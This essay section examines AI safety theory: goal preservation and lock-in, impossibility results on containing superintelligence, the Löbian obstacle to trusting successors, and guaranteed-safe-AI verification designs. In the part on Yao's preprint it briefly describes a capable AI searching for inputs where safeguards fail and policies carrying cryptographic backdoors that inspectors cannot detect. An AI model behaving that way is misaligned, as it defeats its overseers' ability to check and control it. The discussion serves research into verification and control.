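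An invented example shows what the conclusion depends on. AI passes through three levels of power. Humanity can recover from a failure at the first or second level, but a failure at the third is an existential catastrophe. The chance of failure at each level is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them, except in two cases, where AI stays at the third level until it fails. The table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe in each case.

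| Third level | After an early failure | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure certain | Development stops for good | 25% | 81% |
| Failure certain | Development resumes | 100% | 100% |
| Failure possible | Development stops for good | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Failure possible | Development resumes | 50% | 10% |

Safety measures do harm only in the first row, where failure at the top is certain and an early failure would have ended the climb. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a similar objection, about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the town and city cannot be saved, it is still right to save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. They reply that nobody can be certain the later attacks will succeed, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. So a lot depends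 on whether early disasters lead people to stop for good, which the incidents of 2026 did not do.

To defend the premise that failure is certain, the three philosophers argue that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. Hitting a dartboard's bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Regulators could check for this pattern in real systems by tracking the resources needed for each further tenfold cut in the failure rate. If the whole argument is right, we should not start developing advanced AI. The philosophers mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence, so their argument leaves room for a safe plan.

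### Copying a goal without loss

Digital systems can preserve information very reliably with modest resources, so getting closer to perfection doesn't always become much harder. This is the main reply to the claim that selection must eventually corrupt an AI's aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) would make it possible to preserve detailed values or goals perfectly far into the future. They also argue that institutions built on such systems could, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

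Suppose a system stores several copies of its goal, and each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in each period. At the end of the period the system compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two are corrupt, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With nine copies, at least five have to be corrupt, and the probability falls to about 0.00000001. This assumes the worst case, in which all corrupt copies agree.

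A fixed number of copies is still certain to fail eventually, because the same small risk returns every period. Nine copies have about a 1.2% chance of failing within a million periods. But each extra pair of copies makes failure at least 25 times less likely. If the system uses nine copies for the first million periods and adds two every time its age grows tenfold, each tenfold stretch contributes less than half as much risk as the one before. The total chance that the goal is ever lost then stays below 2%, and the system would be using only 21 copies as it approached a trillion periods. Starting with eleven copies keeps the total chance below 0.1%.

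Voting among stored copies answers part of Landry's argument. Selection needs differences that last from one generation to the next, and voting removes differences between the copies before they can spread. Monitors don't have to judge whether a change is harmful, since comparing the copies reveals any altered digit.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a software flaw or an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance per period of corrupting all of them at once, the chance of failure within a million periods is 63%, however many copies there are. The system that counts the votes can fail too. Engineers can measure how often errors affect several copies together, but measuring a risk as small as one in a million requires a very long record.

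Voting also can't correct a flaw that was there from the start, because every copy agrees on it. If developers give a system a goal that neglects human freedom, error correction will preserve that mistake. And the method works only if engineers can store the goal separately from everything else the system learns. In a neural network, the same numbers may hold both its aims and its knowledge, so learning can change both. Comparing copies would then show that something had changed, but not whether the system had learned a fact or acquired a new aim. Researchers could test whether learning changes a model's aims by giving it new knowledge and checking whether its choices shift in unrelated cases.

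Even a perfectly preserved goal doesn't guarantee the intended effects. Landry's concern includes what factories and machines do to their surroundings, and comparing files can't correct those effects. Storing goals also wouldn't stop systems from competing. A system that keeps its goal but grows slowly may fall behind rivals that drop every constraint, unless it can limit their growth.

### Lock-in

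An institution strong enough to hold back all its rivals forever could remove the pressures that threaten a safe path. It could also make a bad outcome permanent, which is called *lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues say that such institutions could preserve a wide variety of values, and a dictator's values would be no harder to copy than anyone else's. If a regime kept everybody alive but gave them no influence, error correction would prevent it from ending in the usual ways, such as through the death of a ruler or the gradual weakening of an ideology.

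One precaution is to store a rule that lets people change the goal. Later generations could then correct their founders' mistakes, but they could also make new ones. If the chance of an irreversible, disastrous change stayed constant from century to century, even a small chance would make such a change almost certain eventually. The process for amending the goal would therefore also have to become safer over time, and storing more copies of the rule wouldn't achieve that.

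## Do mathematical impossibility results rule out safety, or only proof of it?

A system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. Several computer scientists claim that mathematics already rules out safe advanced AI. This is a stronger claim than predictions about competition and selection, which can turn out wrong. But most of their sound theorems concern what people can prove or check about a system, not whether it is safe.

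### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Any method that works for some programs will fail for others (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

Suppose a program H always predicts correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when it runs on its own code. If H predicts that P stops, D runs forever. If H predicts that P runs forever, D stops. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H can't exist.

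In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The proof uses a property that some program G has but a program that runs forever without output does not. (If the silent program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) To find out whether P stops on an input, one can write a new program that first runs P on that input and then behaves like G. The new program has the property if and only if P stops, so a procedure that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem.

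Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in data D about the world and acts on its output. The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether R will harm people when it runs on D. To show that no such procedure exists, they describe a program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then performs a harmful action. This program harms people if and only if T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

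The proof correctly shows that no single procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. But it doesn't show that every program is harmful, or that nobody can prove a particular program harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a provably harmless program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

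Alfonseca and colleagues get from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence, R, can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. But if R will run whatever program it receives and then do harm, anyone can show that R is unsafe by giving it a program that stops at once. No algorithm can decide for every other input whether it leads to harm. The ability to run any program isn't dangerous in itself, since an ordinary laptop has it, up to the limits of its memory.

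Because real computers have finite memory, the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input has 2ⁿ possible states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Even with only 300 bits, though, that is about 10⁹⁰ steps, so the calculation would take too long in practice.

### Build only what people can check

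Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control strategy must let every harmless program act. Engineers can drop this requirement and use a checker that approves only programs that come with a formal proof of harmlessness. Checking a proof line by line always finishes. The checker will reject many harmless programs, but it will approve no harmful one if the specification is right and the proof's assumptions are true. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people must accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but with this checker every error can be a rejection of a harmless program.

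CSER similarly replies that people can build AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and can write its code to be easier to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but point out that engineers can construct infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want systems to be constrained so that they always stop after finitely many steps.

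Safe parts don't always make a safe whole. A program that reads private files and a program that sends emails may each be harmless until somebody connects them. Stopping doesn't guarantee safety either, because a system can cause a disaster before it stops. So engineers need a property that still holds when they combine the parts, and they have to prove that it does.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider and reject the proposal to restrict AI to checkable programs. They argue that a superintelligence needs a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The point about language is weak, because people can also write checkable programs, such as the "I am not dangerous" program, in a fully general language. The point about sensors is stronger, because a proof about a system that acts in the world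 has to cover everything the system may meet there. CSER also grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. It is still an open question whether a checkable AI could be useful enough that companies would build it instead of an uncheckable one, and computability theory can't settle it.

### Safe programs that nobody can prove safe

Some programs are harmless even though a given set of axioms can't prove it. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that searches for a proof that it never stops, and stops if it finds one. The argument can be adapted to safety with a program that searches for a proof, from some set of axioms, that it will never harm anyone, and harms somebody as soon as it finds one. If the axioms prove only true statements, they can't prove that the program is harmless, because it would then find the proof and harm somebody. The search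 therefore never succeeds, and the program never harms anyone.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, show that the same thing can happen with ZFC, the axioms behind most of modern mathematics. A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of states. They first describe a machine that lists every statement ZFC can prove and stops if it finds a contradiction. It runs for ever if and only if ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC can't prove this.

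ZFC might still prove the false statement that the machine stops, because a consistent theory can have false theorems. According to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018), one standard way to exclude this is to assume ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency.

Yedidia and Aaronson took a different route to build an actual machine with few states. Their 7,910-state machine tests a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, and it runs forever if and only if a theory somewhat stronger than ZFC is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that this relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. Others have since built smaller machines that search directly for a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice, whose omission makes no difference here). The smallest known had 432 states in August 2025. By 21 October 2026,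 Vladimir Reshetnikov had reduced this to 215, with a computer-checked proof written with Claude's help.

If engineers built a system to take a harmful action when such a search ended, the system would be harmless as long as ZF is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe. ZF couldn't prove the system harmless, but a stronger theory could. "Unprovable" therefore means unprovable from particular axioms, and in this case the failure to prove safety from those axioms is no evidence of danger.

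Being unable to prove that a design is safe can still matter to people who have to choose one. Suppose engineers have ten designs, five of them safe, and no test can show which five. The safe designs are still safe, but given what the engineers know, any design they pick has only a 50% chance of being safe.

The record-holding machines show that unprovability can arise at 215 states, but not how often it gets in the way, and people have to design such machines deliberately. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) cited about 40 Turing machines with just five states that people believed would never stop, though nobody had proved it. The preprint took this as a sign of how hard it would be to check a superintelligence. Researchers have since determined which five-state machines stop, using a machine-checked proof, and a leading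 theory conference accepted the paper on it, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). They did this even though no procedure settles the question for all machines. Larger programs aren't always harder to check, either, since a million lines that each print a word would be tedious but easy.

### Less than 100% safe

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) quotes a distinction by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Calling something "impossible" can mean that someone has proved mathematically, from stated axioms, that it can't be done, or just that the speaker can't see a way to do it. Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

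He defines the control problem as the question of how people can enjoy the benefits of an intelligence greater than their own and still stay "safely in control" of it. A theorem would need exact meanings for "safely" and "in control". If "safely" means with no chance of catastrophe, almost no plan is safe, even one without AI, because an asteroid might hit the Earth. That doesn't rule out a 99% chance of survival. Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion is consistent with any error rate above zero, however small.

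Yampolskiy writes that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity either survives or doesn't, but before the outcome is known, a 1% risk is much better than a 50% risk. His view is more plausible over an unlimited future. Even then, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. To rule that out, he would need to show that the risk can't shrink fast enough, not only that it never reaches zero.

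Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that a solution to that case would also cover the easier ones. But failure in the hardest case is little evidence about the others. He says that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified, and he leaves the average and easy cases to future work. He expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but that prediction assumes people will build such a system, which they wouldn't do under a lasting ban.

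### Rare policies and hard checks

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". In its framework, a policy π assigns an output to every input. An output is safe if its harm score is zero, and the alignment error of π is the share of inputs, weighted by some measure, that get an unsafe output. A policy is perfectly safe if it gives a safe output for every input.

Yao's first argument is that safe policies are rare. The proof considers a system that takes a string of m bits and outputs one bit, so there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. If only one is safe and m is ten, a random policy has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being safe. The arithmetic is right, but the proof assumes that only one policy is safe. If either output were harmless for half of the 1,024 possible inputs, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ safe policies. Safe policies would still be extremely rare, but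 that doesn't make them impossible to find. Meaningful sentences are also extremely rare among strings of letters, and people write them all the time because they don't pick letters at random.

Yao makes a stronger claim about neural networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Yao claims that the networks that are safe with a margin of at least ε have *measure zero*, which means that a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of producing one. Yao argues in the proof that a tiny change to a safe network's weights can always push its margin below ε. This argument fails when the margin starts above ε because, by Yao's own account, the margin changes continuously with the weights. If a network has a margin of 0.3 and needs 0.2, all sufficiently small changes to its weights leave it safe, so the safe networks around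 it fill a region of positive volume.

The preprint's own experiment is also evidence against the safe set having measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, only 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 0.01, but a set of measure zero would almost certainly have produced none. Even a set of measure zero can be reachable. A ball rolling around a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, though a randomly chosen point in the bowl has zero probability of being that one. Yao's argument that training paths almost never meet the safe set assumes that the set is extremely thin and that training doesn't pull towards it.

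#### How hard is the check?

Yao's result about verification is sounder. Any logical formula with m true-or-false variables can be turned into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is *coNP-complete*. A single counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

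This is hardness in the worst case. Some formulas are easy, such as "A or not A" with a million irrelevant variables, and engineers can choose designs that lead to easy ones. The worst case matters more if an opponent chooses the system. Yao argues that a capable AI could search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, and also describes policies with cryptographic backdoors that inspectors would find very hard to detect. That is a good reason not to approve a system merely because inspectors found nothing wrong. But a checker that requires a proof of safety would reject any system without one, including the backdoored system.

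The proof also covers only error thresholds below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. Because 2^(−m) is less than one in a billion once m reaches 30, the theorem applies at a tolerance of one error in a billion only to systems with at most 29 input bits, and a computer can test all 537 million possible inputs to a system of that size. Yao claims instead that society will demand about this tolerance and that it falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would rule out an error rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of input bits. The tests would have to resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if someone is deliberately looking for failures.

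Even an error rate of one in a billion might not be low enough. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second at that rate would fail about once every 11.6 days. If every error were a catastrophe, a 99% chance of avoiding one for a century would require an error rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵, which is too low for ordinary testing to verify. The calculation treats each error as final, though, so it doesn't account for anyone noticing an error and correcting it.

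#### Other claims

Yao correctly proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is unsafe elsewhere. This doesn't show that any particular policy that passed is unsafe. Another theorem, that no list of alignment techniques can cover every policy, is false as stated. A single technique can cover every policy by ignoring the one it receives and always returning one that does nothing, which is safe but useless.

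A broader argument, the "Enumeration Paradox", is that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, yet they would need all the rules to produce the examples that teach safety. But people can often judge an example without knowing a rule, as when parents teach children what a dog is without defining one. The examples may still miss rare disasters, which is a serious practical difficulty but not a logical contradiction.

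### Kinks are not disasters

In a second preprint, Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, relies on the fact that neural networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function. Yao argues that any system with this ability that is complex enough to be useful must be full of "catastrophic" points. The main inequality, slightly abbreviated, is

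safe share of inputs ≤ K × e^(−αC/δᵈ),

where C is the network's complexity, d is the number of input dimensions, δ is the size of a disturbance, and K and α are constants. As C grows, the safe share falls towards zero.

The preprint never defines "safe" here. It uses "catastrophe" mostly in the sense of catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics, to mean a place where a function's slope or behaviour changes sharply. A ReLU network has many kinks where its straight pieces meet, just as a tax schedule has one at the edge of each bracket. The network's output doesn't jump at these kinks, and a kink is not in itself harmful.

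A simple counterexample refutes the inequality under any reasonable definition of safety. If all the weights in a network's last layer are zero, its output is constant, however large the network is. If that output is harmless, the network is safe on every input. The inequality also reverses the effect of δ. A smaller disturbance is less likely to cross a kink, so the safe share should grow as δ shrinks, but in the formula it falls. Another bound in the same preprint has the correct direction. In a worked example, Yao puts the greatest safe complexity at 0.000028, so even a network with a single unit would be about 36,000 times too complex.

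Yao also cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney to support the claim that almost every smooth function has catastrophic points packed densely everywhere. But in Whitney's classic result on maps from one plane to another, the singular points typically lie along curves, with a few isolated cusps.

A trained network computes only one function. Even if the family of all neural networks includes terrible functions, it doesn't follow that a given trained network computes one of them. Assuming that it does again confuses arbitrary programs with particular ones.

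Yao's best evidence is *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a badly wrong answer. They are a real weakness of existing networks, and attackers can find them, but this doesn't prove that every useful network must have them or that each one leads to a disaster. Yao concedes that random inputs rarely trigger such failures. Yao also claims that no safety checker for neural networks can be reliable, because it would have to be a universal approximator itself. But a proof checker doesn't need that ability, since it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, whatever system wrote the proof.

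### Can a system trust its successor?

Mathematical logic creates a difficulty that matters especially over the long run. Suppose an AI system may take an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a more capable successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, shows why the obvious way for the first system to approve its successor fails, even though intuitively the first system should be able to approve it.

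The first system can't check all of its successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will think of actions that it can't foresee. So it has to reason in general terms. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved from T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, the first system needs the principle

if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.

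By *Löb's theorem*, for any statement φ, if a formal system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. A system that could prove "if I prove this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action would therefore prove that every action is safe, including one that kills everybody.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Adding the assumption that φ is false gives a larger theory, which proves that T doesn't prove φ. If the larger theory were inconsistent, T would prove φ, so the larger theory also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The larger theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

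A system can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₂₀ can trust one that uses T₁₉, but after 20 handovers the chain reaches T₀, which can't approve a successor in this way. Starting with a higher theory allows more handovers, but still only finitely many, so this method can't support a plan that needs an endless series of successors. Each new system would also accept fewer proofs than the last, even as it became more capable in other ways.

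Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered technical ways around the obstacle but said that these only partly solved the problem. Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so a descending chain doesn't have to end. However, consistency is weaker than truth, and some schemes with more self-trust lead to what Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*. In this paradox, a system has to press a button at some point, but every day it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself, and the button is never pressed.

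Other researchers stopped requiring certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within an arbitrarily small error. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that gradually learns to trust its own later beliefs about mathematics. Its guarantees hold in the long run, but with no useful limit on how long that takes, so they give little assurance about the first successor that could cause a catastrophe.

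The successor may be safe despite Löb's theorem, and people who accept stronger axioms than the system's may be able to prove it. Engineers can also have a fixed gate test each action directly. The first system would then need to prove only that its successor can't alter or bypass the gate, rather than that everything the successor proves is true. In a chemical plant, for example, the gate could block any command that would set a valve outside an approved range. This works for valves because people can list the acceptable settings, but nobody has such a list for everything a superintelligence might do.

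## What would a formal proof of safety contain, and how far has the work got?

The safety of most actions depends on what happens afterwards, so engineers can't list the safe ones in advance as they can list a valve's acceptable settings. To prove that a gate lets only safe actions through, they have to describe the world as well as the machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that would provide such a proof, called *guaranteed safe AI*.

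### A model, a specification and a verifier

These designs add three parts to the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, and produces a formal proof or at least a bound on the probability of failure.

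The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that describing the part of the world that matters may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They admit that only experience can show in which fields this is true.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

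| Part | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect, which AI may help to write and human experts audit in full at level 3 | A model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics (4), or no model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language that an AI interprets | Formal rules for a few properties (3), up to rules that AI writes and people audit piece by piece (5) | Hand-written rules for safety in general (6), or everything people might want in every situation (7) |
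| Verifier (0–10) | None, or a set of tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran for ever | Known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound bound on the chance of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks it. One system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it. But a strong verifier doesn't make up for a weak model, because a rigorous proof based on a simulator that nobody can read might be about a world that doesn't resemble ours.

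### A dose limit with a proof

Suppose an AI decides how much painkiller a hospital pump gives a patient, and a small controller sits between the AI and the pump. Once a minute the AI requests an amount r, which can't be negative. The controller adds up everything it has released in the previous 59 minutes, calls the total s, and releases

d = min(r, 10 − s)

units. If it has released 7 units and the AI requests 50, the pump gets 3. The specification is that no 60 consecutive minutes contain more than 10 units.

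The proof works by induction. At the start the controller has released nothing, so the limit holds. Suppose it has held up to now. Then s is at most 10, because the previous 59 minutes are part of an hour that met the limit and no dose is negative. The controller releases at most 10 − s, so the new hourly total, s + d, is also at most 10. The limit therefore holds forever, whatever the AI requests.

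This proof needs no world model because it concerns only the numbers that the controller sends to the pump. Proving that a patient is protected takes further assumptions. Suppose the engineers also program the controller to release nothing while a sensor shows fewer than eight breaths a minute. They can easily prove that the program obeys this rule, but the proof covers the sensor's reading, not the patient's breathing.

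| Part | What people have to assume | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory | The chip runs the program as written and keeps the record of past doses | A nurse changes the battery, the record resets to zero, and the pump can give another 10 units at once |
| Pump | One unit in the program is one unit in the vein | The pump is worn, or the pharmacy has sent a double-strength bottle |
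| Sensor | The reading matches the patient's breathing | The sensor slips and picks up the movement of the bed |
| Patient | 10 units an hour is safe | The patient is frail or has taken another sedative |

Engineers can build some of these assumptions into the model. If measurements show that the pump never gives more than 5% too much, they can lower the controller's limit to 9.5 units an hour. The patient then gets at most 9.975 units an hour, and the theorem covers what leaves the pump as well as what the program requests. But the theorem now relies on the 5% figure, which has to be measured again as the pump wears out. The specification also doesn't require the controller to relieve pain, so a controller that never releases any drug would meet it.

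Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how such assumptions weaken over time. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. The policy then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step an hour and an ε of one in a million, this guarantees a 99.1% chance of safety over a year but only 42% over a century. Guaranteeing a 99% chance over a century requires an ε of about one in 87 million. The true chance of safety may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

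### Proofs that travel with the code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want gates like this throughout the world's machinery. They start from *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the computer rejects any program whose developer can't supply a proof.

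A program could still do harm on a machine that skips the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose *provably compliant hardware*, which physically can't run code without a valid proof. In their example, a terrorist group using AI to design and spread a virus would have to get past a series of checks. The design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was harmless, chips would not run uncertified AI, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without proofs of their own.

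The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If a proof has 50 lines, with 20 possible moves at each line, someone looking for it faces about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, while a checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 lines follows from the earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics. A superintelligence could write the proof and a simple program could check it, so people wouldn't have to trust the superintelligence. However, checking time grows with the length of the proof, and there is no guarantee that every useful safety property has a short one.

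Developers of proof-carrying code have to discover how to do a task, specify what the program must do, write the program, and prove that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control the specification, with AI helping to complete it, and AI to handle the other steps. They expect AI to learn a task with a neural network and then rewrite what it learned as ordinary code, because a neural network's workings look too messy to verify. Such a rewrite may be impossible for the most valuable abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Dalrymple and colleagues' gate avoids the problem by checking the network's outputs, but somebody then has to specify which outputs are safe.

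Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AGI, because powerful AI would probably find and exploit any weakness in a system that hasn't been proved safe. The danger is real, but an unproved system doesn't necessarily have a weakness that an attacker can reach.

### What people and AI have proved

The best-known verified programs took years of expert work. The first full proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in C into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the programs do.

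Later bugs mostly confirmed the value of these proofs and showed their limits. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert. They found none in its verified middle stages, but found some in the same stages of every other compiler they tested. In 2018, the Meltdown flaw let ordinary programs on many Intel chips read protected memory by measuring small timing differences. seL4's developers had to add a defence because their proofs covered what the kernel computes, not how long the chip takes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

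AI has greatly reduced the effort this kind of work takes. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
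|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus checker | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

People often quote the right-hand column, which shows what a user could achieve by trying all nine models. Dafny and Verus automatically fill in much of each proof, while Lean requires more steps to be written out. The models had also trained on Lean mainly as a language for mathematics. The programs were typically under 100 lines long.

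Bursuc and colleagues also checked a small random sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Models sometimes met a weak specification with a trivial program, so the proof was valid but the program didn't do what was intended.

On DafnyBench, an older test, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, and all models together reached 96%. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, points out that DafnyBench supplies the program, and models only have to add missing hints that help the checker. It doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or work across a whole code repository.

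*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026), a more realistic test, turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent had to write each project's functions and prove that they met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, or 63%, and no agent completed any of the ten hardest. The unsolved projects mostly involved properties that depend on many files at once, such as whether a protocol stays consistent. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the shared set of smaller results they needed. A rewrite that made one proof easier could also break another.

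In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a specification for a toy bank requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program that created the account and wiped out everybody else's money would meet this specification, so Ye and colleagues constrain each function with several specifications that interact. They also let agents prove that a specification is impossible to meet or that a reference program is wrong, and the agents found several errors that human reviewers had missed.

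AI has advanced faster in pure mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems written in formal language, rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. More recently, Claude helped with the proof for the 215-state Turing machine.

Progress on world models is harder to measure. The main public effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when he co-wrote the 2024 paper. By early 2025 the programme was paying researchers to develop a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty. Somebody would still have to write the world models in that language and show that they fit the real world.

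### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that these proposals greatly overstate what formal methods can do. Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer him and other critics.

#### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's main objection is that a proof concerns a mathematical description, while the danger is in the physical world. For example, engineers verified the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't cover the landing or a faulty transistor.

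Ammann agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can widen a model's predictions until they include everything that might happen, and then prove safety for all of it. The 5% allowance for the pump works this way.

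Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Ammann again replies that a model that allows a range of starting points doesn't need the exact one. This is correct in principle, but a range wide enough to include the true starting point may be too wide to prove anything useful. If engineers know only that a patient's tolerance for a drug lies between 0 and 100 units, they can't prove that any dose above zero is safe.

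In comments on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. He also asks why anyone with a guarantee would need to monitor the system in use, as advocates recommend. Ammann answers that monitoring can show when the model no longer fits reality, so that a simpler backup can take over. This is sensible engineering, but it means the guarantee holds only while the model fits.

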